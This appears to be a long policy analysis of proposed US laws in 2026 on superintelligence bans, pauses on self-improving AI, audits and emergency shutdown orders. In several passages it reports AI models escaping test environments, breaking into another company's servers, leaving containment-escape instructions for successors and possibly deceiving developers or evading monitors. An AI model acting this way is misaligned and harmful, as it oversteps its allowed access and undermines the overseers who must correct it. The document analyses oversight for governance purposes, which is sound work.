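
OpenAI also released its Astra model on September 3. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning, so if Brockman was right, Astra probably met the first definition, which required a system only to match humans. The later wording requires a system to be better than humans, which is closer to what researchers mean by superintelligence.

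The difference matters most for models with uneven abilities. Suppose a model beats specialists in mathematics and coding but fails at visual tasks a child could manage, such as counting the chairs in a photograph. Despite these failures, it would very probably count as superintelligence under the September 3 definition, which only requires a model to match humans across a broad range of tasks. Mathematics and coding include many tasks, and a model that good at both would almost certainly also write and translate as well as most people.

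Under the September 23 definition, someone would have to list the domains of human thought and show that the model beats people in most of them. Winning in two fields would not be enough, so the ban would probably not cover this model. That is uncertain because neither summary specifies which humans to use for comparison. The model might beat an average adult in law, medicine, history and fifty foreign languages, but lose to the best specialist in each. The result also depends on the list of domains, since the model would do far better on a list of university subjects than on one that gave equal weight to sight, movement and judging other people's moods.

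The new department could settle these points in its rules. But courts expect a criminal law to make clear in advance what it forbids, and a researcher facing 20 years in prison would have a good argument that "most domains" is too vague.

A model that fell outside the definition could still be covered by other parts of the bill. The pause would apply if its training used enough computing power, and the ban would apply if it had the precursor characteristics. Del Schlangen objects to the precursor provision in *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, arguing that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The September 23 release supports this reading. As evidence that the law is urgent, it cites existing models' ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers,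 create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI.

Casar told reporters, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." That could still be true if companies can remove the forbidden abilities under the department's supervision. This may be feasible for some abilities but looks very hard for others. For example, a model that is good at finding security flaws can help both defenders and attackers, and both would lose that help if the skill were removed.

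### Support and formal status

Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrain. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", the Los Angeles Times reported. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Both would accept a law that might end their own work, but these endorsements are not enough to establish how common that view is among their colleagues.

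The environmental group Food & Water Watch backed the bill in a petition, *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Some people who worry about superintelligence withheld full support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Earlier in September, he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping.

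Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on September 23, and it went to the same committee as the data center bill. Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, with Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, among its original backers. It went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, which deals with the organization of the executive branch. In early November both versions were still in committee.

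The sponsors said the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. On November 4, the day after Democrats won both, Ansari wrote that a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence should be at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January before Congress can act on it.

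### Would a pause hand the lead to China?

The most common objection to both bills is that American companies would stop while Chinese companies caught up. Mike Johnson had used this argument against an emergency session, and Trump made a version of it at the United Nations on September 22. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said, and he said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". He also announced that the government would now call all AI "super intelligence", a use of the term unrelated to its meaning in Sanders's bill.

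The objection assumes that the United States is ahead, which few people in Washington dispute. But the larger the lead, the weaker the objection. If Trump is right about the size of the lead, a short pause would be fairly safe, and the objection applies mainly to a long one.

It also assumes that China would carry on, and the evidence on this is mixed. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. In 2024, a framework from its national cybersecurity standards committee listed AI becoming uncontrollable as a possible future risk. That November, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in 2025 China proposed an international organization for cooperation on AI. When Sanders unveiled the bill, Xi was about to meet Trump at the White House for talks, with AI safety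 due to be a central subject. China therefore takes at least some of the risks seriously and wants to help write international rules.

None of those steps commits China to stopping the training of more capable models, though, and its government has had a plan since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. Sanders was still urging Trump to negotiate a pause with Xi, so there was no agreement for a U.S. law to build on. If the United States stopped alone, China would probably continue at first.

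Whether China would overtake the United States during the pause is harder to judge. The sponsors reply partly that export controls would slow Chinese developers, who need advanced chips. The data center bill would impose such controls directly, while the September bill makes them one of several policies for preventing superintelligence abroad. A pause would also leave Chinese companies with fewer new American models to learn from. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on its models' output. But export controls cannot recover chips that China already has, and they give it more reason to develop its own. Neither bill limits how long its halt could last, so Chinese companies might have years to catch up.

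The last premise is that it would be worse for China to lead than for both countries to keep racing. Trump's remark assumes that the winner would control what it built. Sanders and Casar think nobody would. If they are right, a superintelligence built in either country would be equally dangerous to both. But a pause by the United States alone wouldn't protect Americans from one built in China. China could also gain a military advantage from systems well short of superintelligence, and those systems may be quite feasible to control.

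The sponsors need a treaty, and the bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department to pursue one. Sanders compared the task to the nuclear arms talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Those talks show that rivals can agree to limit a dangerous technology, but they are a poor model for stopping before the other side does. Reagan had already placed new missiles in Western Europe when the two leaders agreed in 1987 to eliminate that class of weapon, and each side could count and inspect what the other destroyed.

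An earlier case, the nuclear testing halt of 1958, is closer to what Sanders proposes. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing without a treaty. The halt held for almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later. The three countries signed a partial test ban in 1963. The 1958 halt depended on both sides stopping at about the same time and being able to detect most violations. A secret training run would be harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, though inspectors could at least monitor large data centers.

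The findings in the data center bill cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in 2026 that they would support slowing down if other countries did too. Casar acknowledged that people in the industry had objected to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for federal rules, but it doesn't address China.

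On the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Amodei and Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that their companies were prepared to slow down if safety required it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneering AI researcher, told the same meeting that the race was "not a law of nature" but "the product of choices". Bengio is right that governments could choose differently, but the United States cannot choose for China. A bill whose pause took effect only when China accepted equivalent limits would meet most of the objection, but it would also let China decide whether American companies ever stopped.

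### What a halt would cost in medicine and science

Another objection would hold even if China stopped too. More capable AI could help scientists find new treatments and materials, and people would go without those benefits during a halt. Years before Sanders wrote either bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, was already arguing against restricting AI over harms that had not yet happened, because such limits also prevent benefits.

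Casar seemed to share some of the hope, telling reporters that AI could lead to "medical breakthroughs" and that the bill would not pause all systems. Many scientific tools would fall far below the threshold of 10^25 operations. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins and helped win a Nobel Prize in 2024, needed less than a thousandth of that. But researchers also increasingly use large general-purpose models, and the pause would stop companies from fine-tuning those for medicine. The data center moratorium would limit how many hospitals could use a medical model more than it would keep a company from improving one.

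About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a pause that delayed it by one year would result in six million more deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the pause would save as many lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by roughly 0.07 percentage points. People who share Jacob Coxon's fears would expect a well-designed pause to reduce the risk by much more than that, but those who think China would build the same system a few months later may doubt that an American pause would reduce it at all.

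The case against the permanent ban is stronger, because the ban would give up the benefits of superintelligence for good, even if scientists later learned to build it safely. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, responded on the day Sanders announced the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). He accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for a number of years, but opposed a permanent ban by one country.

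The September ban is stricter than the prohibition proposed in a statement by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, which Sanders's March bill quotes in its findings. The statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, and "strong public buy-in". The September ban does not include these conditions, so even if both were met, Congress would have to change the law before anyone could begin developing superintelligence.

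## Proposals aimed at AI that improves itself

On September 28, 2026, five days after Sanders introduced the superintelligence ban, Representative Ro Khanna announced a narrower bill that would prohibit recursive self-improvement, the process of AI building more capable AI. The prohibition would end once federal safeguards existed, so it is a pause, though press reports called it a ban.

Such a law could stop the development many researchers fear most and leave other uses of AI alone. But AI companies already use AI for much of their own research, so the law would have to specify how much is allowed.

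### The Human Control Over AI Act

Khanna does not appear to have introduced the bill by early December. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes the summary he gave CNBC in September. The article gives no legal definition of self-improvement, which a court would need most.

The bill would prohibit models that recursively self-improve and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. Both prohibitions would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The ban on changing shutdown controls looks much easier to enforce than the ban on self-improvement. An investigator can usually establish afterwards whether a model rewrote a particular control, but "self-improvement" could describe thousands of small changes, most of them harmless.

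The new agency would write safety rules and license the training and deployment of models. It would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The list omits Meta, although one of Meta's models had also broken into an outside system. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report directly to the agency. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

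Under Khanna's version, employees could face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or for knowingly deploying an unauthorized system. Knowledge is harder to prove than recklessness, which would be enough under the Sanders-Casar bill, so a researcher who honestly misjudged what a system could do would be safer under Khanna's version.

Khanna said he based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including METR, rather than on executives' requests. He told CNBC he wanted it to be "a model to give voice to the AI safety community", which sounds more like a statement of position than a plan for a quick vote. A quick vote was not possible anyway. Common Dreams reported that, the day after the announcement, Mike Johnson said he hoped any guardrails would be "voluntary", and Trump said the technology companies would be "policing each other".

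### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a post that September on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

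The code figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because an engineer can have Claude write the whole program but still choose the experiment and interpret the results. The 26% figure is closer to legislators' concerns, because leading a piece of work presumably includes deciding how to do it.

Fist, Khan and colleagues make a similar distinction in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, which the Institute for Progress published in August 2026. They say that automating AI research requires both software engineering and "research taste", the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. The evidence is stronger on engineering, where the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they would take a person, has been doubling roughly every seven months. There is less evidence on taste, but in one Anthropic project on an open problem in AI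 safety, models that proposed and tested their own hypotheses improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days.

Nobody knows when AI will fully automate AI research. In a simple forecast, METR projected that AI would automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Some company leaders have given earlier dates. Sam Altman has said OpenAI aims to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028, and Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously.

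Automating research would not necessarily make AI improve faster, because experiments would still need computing power and each new idea may be harder to find than the last. In August, Fist and colleagues found mixed evidence. Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that progress had sped up, but Epoch AI's did not. By November there was more evidence of a speedup. According to Reason, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. AI does best on such tasks, so the speedup may be smaller for messier work.

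### Lawful, reportable or banned?

AI can progress gradually from completing an engineer's line of code to building its successor alone, and no step is an obvious point for a law to apply. Fist and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI that speeds up AI research, and "fully automated" for research that AI systems run from start to finish. Banning the first would outlaw ordinary programming tools, while a ban on the second would not apply until people were no longer involved, which may be too late. The proposals in Washington range widely between these extremes, and Anthropic's work in August and September 2026 is a useful test of each.

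That work would probably be illegal under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, according to Reason. Instead, it lists six precursor characteristics and bans any system that has one of them, even if a company uses the system only internally. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Because having the capacity is enough, Anthropic could break the law by possessing Claude, even if it used the model only to answer customers' questions.

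The sponsors could reply that automating "the process" means automating all of it, which Claude had not done. In the press release that the Orlando Advocate carried, Casar described the target as the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". But the bill also covers AI that greatly accelerates the work of human researchers, and a company whose model writes nine-tenths of its code would have trouble denying that the model does this. In November, Casar said he wanted a "skinny bill" on self-improvement alone, which he thought might win some Republican votes. When asked how the ban would work, he referred to the September bill, but a skinny bill that copied its wording would have the same problem.

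Under Khanna's proposal, the same work would probably be lawful, though Anthropic would need a license to train and deploy its models. Khanna told NBC that the target was "AI that can train itself" and that the capability did not exist yet, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. He also supports the Sanders-Casar bill, but its sponsors say that existing models can automate research to build smarter AI. Khanna and the sponsors are probably describing the same models and disagreeing about how much human involvement there can be before AI no longer counts as training itself.

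A law that depends on human involvement would have to say what the human must do. In the same filing, Anthropic reported that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. No engineer can read 45 times as much code with the same care. Suppose one employee approves a thousand changes a day, reads ten of them and has never rejected any. The company could truthfully say that a human approved every step, but the AI would be doing the research. A workable definition might require that a person understand the main results and have a realistic chance to stop the work, though investigators would find that harder to check than a record of approval.

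On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a way around much of this difficulty. A company would have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study each model before it helps build the next one. If a wait of that length applied to every generation, there could be at most four to six generations a year, however quickly the AI worked. Claude's research in August would be lawful if the waiting period for the version doing it had ended.

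Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on models that advance the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). During the wait, the company can still use those models for safety and security research if it has judged them safe for internal use. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations a year, a much weaker limit than the one Amodei wants Congress to enact. The proposed law would also let regulators extend the wait or block a model's training or internal use if the risk were unacceptable. The law's wait would apply only to models with substantially greater capabilities, so a company could try to avoid it by making many small improvements.

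On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would give California the power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the cap would apply to the computing power a company uses to have AI do AI research. Anthropic's work would be legal up to that limit. The state legislature has not yet acted on the recommendations.

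Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would allow the research but require some reporting about its risks. According to Fist and colleagues' summary of the July text, a developer would have to publish how it reviews risk assessments when deciding to use a model internally. It would also have to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks it sees from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. None of these duties would clearly require Anthropic to disclose that Claude led 26% of its research.

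The AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill from June 2026, comes closer to requiring reports on self-improvement itself. It covers internal models that have shown they can "materially accelerate or automate" advanced AI development "when unprompted". If Claude started improving a training program without being asked, that would be reportable, but an engineer's request is a prompt, so most of the work behind Anthropic's figures would probably not be. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, also includes incident reporting in her framework for AI.

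Such duties would fill a gap in state law. California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models. But Fist and colleagues found that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had broken into other companies' systems.

A month after the Hugging Face break-in, George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a lighter bipartisan bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. It would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models by voluntary agreement, to track how well AI can do AI research. Evaluators could request a company's own estimates of how much development work it completes without human review, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides'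 office. Anthropic's 26% is close to the kind of number they would want. But because the testing program is voluntary, they would have little leverage over a company that refuses.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, took the mildest approach. In a letter to federal agencies, he backed a June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity. He also urged the agencies to evaluate AI that could improve itself without human oversight, and favored voluntary federal testing, according to Leodex's *Senator Banks urges Trump administration to evaluate autonomous AI systems*. His letter would not make anything Anthropic did illegal or reportable, but it shows that at least one Republican senator takes AI self-improvement seriously.

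### Preparing for a halt, or stopping first

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues for preparing now and restricting later if necessary. Fist and colleagues wrote their report partly to test the claims in *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by AI company employees. They concluded that progress toward automated research was indeed rapid, but that its dangers were much less well understood.

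They describe three ways it could go wrong. AI might gain abilities, such as designing viruses, faster than anyone could build defenses. A company's methods for monitoring its models might fall behind the models' ability to evade them. They mention a report that an OpenAI model left future models instructions for escaping containment. A company could also become dangerously powerful if its internal models were far better than anything available to the public.

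Fist and colleagues think these risks are serious enough to justify preparation, though not yet a halt. The government would first work out which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. They point out that AI could still advance much faster than it does today under such limits. If companies now make one large advance every few months, for example, a rule that kept them from making one every day would leave plenty of room for progress.

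Congress would give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and the office would place staff inside frontier companies. An earlier Institute for Progress plan called for 184 employees. The measures are meant to be useful even if automated research turns out to be harmless. The paper also raises the concern that an unprepared government would respond to a crisis with worse laws, and gives Sanders's data center moratorium as an example.

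People who want to stop first think there may be too little time for this. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, believes full recursive self-improvement might become possible by the summer of 2027. He says AI progress might then run at 2 to 20 times its present speed, and that limits need to be in place within three to nine months. At ten times the present speed, 20 years of progress at today's rate would happen during a single two-year Congress. Khanna, whose argument depends less on a forecast, said AI companies "shouldn't get to the point" of having the capability before the government acts.

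Fist and colleagues lend this view some support when they warn that AI could accelerate quickly and "with limited warning". Their plan, however, depends on a warning, because CAISI or a company would have to notice that research had crossed a threshold, and someone would then have to act while people still understood what the AI was doing. The thresholds do not exist yet, and Fist and colleagues propose that CAISI start with guidelines.

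Stopping first would also require Congress to define a threshold, and it would have to do so immediately, with less evidence. An error could outlaw the models that programmers use every day. If METR's forecast of 2032 is closer to the truth than Wiblin's, companies would also give up years of useful research before the danger arrived. A halt that applies only in the United States is not obviously safer. Common Dreams quotes Amodei as calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Casar replied that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

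Casar's reply is a fair criticism of voluntary promises, but Amodei was also asking for a law. A mandatory waiting period would be a reasonable compromise if the main danger is speed, because it would limit the pace without anyone having to predict when full automation will arrive. If the forecasts of rapid acceleration were wrong, the drawback would be a delay of two or three months per generation. A waiting period would offer less protection against a model that deceives its developers, since such a model might pass 90 days of study and then help build its successor.

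### Checking what happens inside a company

Self-improvement would happen inside existing data centers, on the same chips that serve customers, and possibly in models the public has never heard of. A regulator would need to know which experiments AI had designed, how much computing power they used and how often a person reviewed the work.

Federal and state law requires companies to disclose very little of this information. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish it voluntarily, and the only disclosure they would require by law is of how companies manage risk. That seems to undercut their plan, because if companies may keep these figures to themselves, the government could easily miss a company crossing a threshold.

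Company records also have limits. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its model had attacked Hugging Face, so even an honest report filed during that week could have been wrong. Anthropic based its 26% estimate on ratings from its own models. An auditor verifying the figure would also have to check those ratings, preferably by having human experts rate a sample of the same work.

This is the main argument for auditors inside the labs. Khanna would require such auditors, and Common Dreams reports that Amodei wants independent evaluators to have "employee-like access". An auditor with that access could compare the logs with what researchers say and see whether reviewers ever reject an AI's proposal. Khanna's penalties for disabling logs would help preserve that evidence. Even so, a few people would supervise a huge amount of automated work. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory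 audits of all frontier developers, said that as models become more powerful "it's harder to conduct oversight of them", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Employees are another source of information. A company would struggle to hide a forbidden research program from hundreds of its engineers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators introduced in May 2025, would strengthen protections for those who report dangers or violations. But as AI does more of the research, the risk grows and fewer people are left who could report it.

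Regulators could also measure the computing itself. Fist and colleagues propose that CAISI and industry form a consortium to develop verification technology, test it on real hardware and build one fully verifiable data center. They are still proposing prototypes, which suggests that regulators could not rely on such technology soon. A meter on a chip could also measure the amount of work more easily than its purpose. Claude fixing a bank's software and Claude fixing Anthropic's training software could produce almost the same readings. California would therefore need both meters and trustworthy records of each job's purpose to enforce its proposed cap. The waiting period would be simpler to check, because an auditor would mainly need to know when a model finished training and when the company first used it to develop a successor.

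Verification would be harder still between countries. Khanna wants a treaty with China that bans recursive self-improvement and provides for monitoring of frontier labs. He told NBC that losing control of AI would be an even bigger risk for China because it is a more closed society, IANS reported. That risk might give Beijing a reason to sign, but foreign inspectors would find it hard to work in a closed society. American companies would also object to Chinese inspectors near their most valuable models. Trump and Xi agreed in September to begin a dialogue on AI risks. Fist and colleagues suggest using those talks to prepare ways of checking compliance. They also want American intelligence agencies to learn how to monitor foreign computing without the other side's help.

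## The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Sanders and Khanna would each halt a whole class of AI development until new federal rules existed. Two bipartisan House bills from July 2026 would let companies keep training more capable models without a license, but a cabinet secretary could order a particular company to stop using a particular system.

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give this power to the Secretary of Commerce. It would also give companies everyday duties, such as publishing safety plans and letting in outside auditors. Lieu and Moran's much shorter AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security and require companies to keep the technical means to carry out an order.

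### The Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte entered AI contests as a teenager, earned a master's degree and then founded a video game company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). Trump has endorsed him several times, and he chairs the House Republican Policy Committee, so his colleagues could not easily dismiss his bill as a Democratic project.

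On June 4, 2026, he and Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft, a text that members release for comment before they introduce a bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covered research funding, schools, fraud and worker training as well as frontier models. Its strictest duties applied to "large frontier developers", companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for Sanders's pause.

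These companies would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covered only harm that a model caused by helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control. Licensed auditors would have checked the companies every six months, and each violation could have cost up to $1 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

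In exchange, states could not have regulated how companies build AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use them. Both this override and the federal transparency and auditing duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. This would have given both sides a reason to negotiate again, since companies would have lost the override and safety advocates the audits.

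Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, as Hendrix (2026) reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Software companies generally prefer one national rule to several state ones. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, and several consumer groups objected to the override, as did Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards. Carson said restricting states would be "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

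Accounts differed on which state laws the draft would displace. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Illinois's new safety law would survive, but Trahan's office said the bill would federalize the frontier safety laws of Illinois, California and New York.

Another complaint, from a safety group, was that the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This criticism was fair, because no section of the draft was devoted to stopping a dangerous model and the fines were small for the biggest companies. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could have paid the maximum fine for one violation every day of the year with less than 1% of that revenue.

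Lieu, who had worked with Obernolte on the House task force in 2024, now co-chaired a Democratic commission on AI. Its co-chairs said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

### What survived in the introduced bill

The sponsors split up the draft because, as a single bill, it might have gone to as many as eight committees. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The rules for frontier models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

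Sources disagree about when the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says Tuesday, which would be July 21. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says June. The official record, reproduced in LegiScan's *US HB9925*, says July 23, which is almost certainly right because the bill's text has a drafting stamp from the morning of July 22. The sponsors probably announced the bill on Tuesday and filed it on Thursday, and the law firm seems to have confused it with the June draft.

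The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) kept the draft's definition of catastrophe and its basic fine but changed much of the rest.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the strictest duties | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same figures, from a single incident; help with cyber weapons also counts |
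| Outside checks | Every six months | At least every six months for the top tier; yearly audits for the top two tiers |
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Same, but up to $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Override of state laws | Laws on AI development, for three years | Laws on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date |
| Expiry of federal duties | After three years | None |
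| Emergency orders | None | Yes |
| Protection of whistleblowers | Yes | None |

The second tier consists of companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor each year, but the auditor would check only whether the company followed its plan. Companies in the top tier would also need an "independent verification organization", a private firm with a federal license, to judge whether the plan was good enough.

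The verifier would compare a model's expected benefits with its catastrophic risk, and the company would pass if the benefits were greater. Suppose a model would save 500 lives a year by speeding up medical research, but has a 1% chance each year of helping someone start an epidemic that kills 10,000 people. That risk amounts to an expected 100 deaths a year, so the company would pass. Many people would accept that trade, but nobody can estimate the benefits or the risk with much confidence, and a company would have a strong incentive to overestimate the benefits.

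A company that received a bad report would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it planned to do, and it would have to publish a redacted copy of the report. The bill sets fines for failing to hire a verifier, refusing access or not replying, but not for disregarding the advice. Federal rules could, however, make some corrections mandatory.

### How an emergency order would work

The most important addition allowed the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

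The bill defines this loosely, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under a literal reading, the Secretary would have to show only that a material risk of a disaster existed now, not that a disaster was close. A model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus might meet that test for as long as it remained in use. A company facing a shutdown would argue that "imminent" has to mean more than this, and a court might agree.

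The process would begin with a provisional order, which the Secretary could issue before completing a full written finding. Normally the company would get a warning and a chance to respond and fix the problem before the order was issued. If the danger were too imminent for that, the Secretary could skip the warning but would have to explain why in writing. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it.

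An order could stop all work on a model or be much narrower, such as barring one group of customers or allowing internal use only with a particular safeguard. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. This would keep a company from escaping the order by retraining the model slightly and giving it a new name.

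A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The company could request an expedited hearing within the first 10 days. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold the hearing and reach a decision, and would have to share the evidence and show that it was adequate. But the Secretary could choose the hearing officer, so the department would in effect judge its own order.

To extend the restriction, the Secretary would need to issue a final order with a written finding that set out the facts. The order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would require a new finding. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the danger had passed.

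The company could challenge the order in court only after it became final, unless it argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. A federal district court in Washington, D.C. would hear the case. The court could overturn an order that was "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, judges usually defer to an agency on technical facts. The order would stay in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspended it, and the losing side could appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

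A company could therefore lose the use of its best model for a month and a half before a judge looked at the evidence. If that model brought in $50 billion a year, the company would lose about $6 billion. This gives one political appointee a lot of power, but a lawsuit over technical evidence might easily outlast the emergency.

The opposite danger, that the Secretary fails to act when an order is needed, seems at least as great under the current president. Under the bill, the Secretary "may" issue an order, but nobody could force a Secretary who thought the risk was exaggerated to issue one. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and Congress would be notified within three days of any order. Neither requirement would help much if the Secretary did nothing after the warning.

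The bill would also take some power away from the government. In an op-ed, Lieu writes that on June 12 the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline. The government had concluded that their safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyber incidents. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's own procedure. Companies that saw what happened to Anthropic may welcome the bill's fixed deadlines and hearing.

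### A break-in during internal testing

Suppose a developer as large as OpenAI is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model. On day 0, several hundred agents escape the test environment and break into another company's servers. As in the Hugging Face case, the developer takes a week to realize its own model is responsible.

The FRONTIER Act would apply even though the model is unreleased, because the bill covers internal use. The break-in would almost certainly be a "critical safety incident", since the bill's list includes loss of control of a model and makes no exception for tests in that case. The company would have to report it to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident had occurred, which means by day 10. The lost week would not itself break this rule. The report would be confidential, and the bill would not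 require the company to tell the victim.

The under secretary could then demand a special assessment from the company's verifier. Suppose the verifier concludes that the risk is catastrophic and imminent, and the Secretary learns this on day 15.

The Secretary's main difficulty would be showing that the potential harm was large enough. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the dangers the bill lists, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An order would depend on what the model could foreseeably do next, since the break-in itself may have done far less harm. The Secretary would have a strong case if the agents had obtained passwords to hospital networks, but an order might not survive a challenge if they had only looked through files for the answers to their test.

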